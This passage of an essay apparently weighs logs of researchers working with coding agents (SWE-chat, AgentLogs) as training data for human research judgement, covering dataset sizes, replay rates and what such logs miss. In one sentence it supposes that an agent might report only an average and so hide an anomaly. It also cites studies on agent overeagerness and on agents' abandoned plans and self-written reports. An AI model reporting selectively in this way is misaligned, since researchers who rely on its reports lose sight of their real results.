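Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code, according to Platformer. A researcher who uses AI to write code types fewer commands and more sentences, because she has to tell an agent what to do and what it did wrong. The software can save this exchange without her having to narrate her work.

The bracket researcher might tell her agent that she doesn't believe the 52%, since it is what a coin flip would give, and ask it to use the head's average output instead of zero. That message contains the doubt from entry 5 and the action from entry 6, and the agent's log above it contains the result she was reacting to. Version histories like those in ResearchTrails lacked both the result and the reason. She has a practical motive to state her reason, because the agent is more likely to choose the right check if she tells it what worries her.

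Several public datasets hold sessions of this kind, though from software development in general. SWE-chat has grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 prompts from developers and 2 million actions by their agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported to public repositories using SpecStory. *AgentLogs* is far bigger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories. Its sessions come from the logs of GitHub's cloud agents, which are visible on public repositories, so nobody had to opt in. This avoids the bias towards volunteers, but the people in the logs may not know that anyone is studying them.

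If 62 alignment researchers each sent agents 20 prompts a day for 200 working days, they would produce 248,000 prompts in a year, slightly more than SWE-chat has now. The researchers would spend no extra time on narration, but someone would still have to review the logs. Only a small share of the material might be usable. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) started with 8,866 SWE-chat sessions and kept those in which software could restore the code to its earlier state and replay the work. That left 206 sessions (2.3%) from 13 developers, a smaller share than Gong and colleagues got from published code histories. Training by imitation doesn't require replay, so it could use many more of the sessions.

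These sessions don't record the thinking a researcher does without the agent. If she likes a result, she may type "good, go on", and the record won't show what she checked before approving it. If she changes her mind on the way home, the next day's session starts with a new request and no explanation. Sessions are also short. The 100 that *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* sampled from SWE-chat had a median of eight turns, so a project lasting months would be spread over many sessions.

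She would also see less. She caught the anomaly in entry 7 because she was looking at the numbers herself. An agent might report only the average, which would hide an anomaly like that.

Many ideas in these sessions will come from the agent. If it suggests the average and the researcher agrees, a model trained on the exchange learns mostly from another model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 82.9% of the sessions in one SWE-chat release, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). A team that wants human judgement would have to train on the developers' messages and use the agent's messages only as context. Even then, people who work with agents every day may come to ask for what agents are good at.

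When the researcher rejects the agent's work, the agent could recover some of the missing reasons by asking her why, once, before carrying on. This would follow Ericsson and Simon's advice on timing and might take her ten seconds. But their theory also predicts that someone who expects to be asked for reasons may start choosing the options that are easiest to explain.
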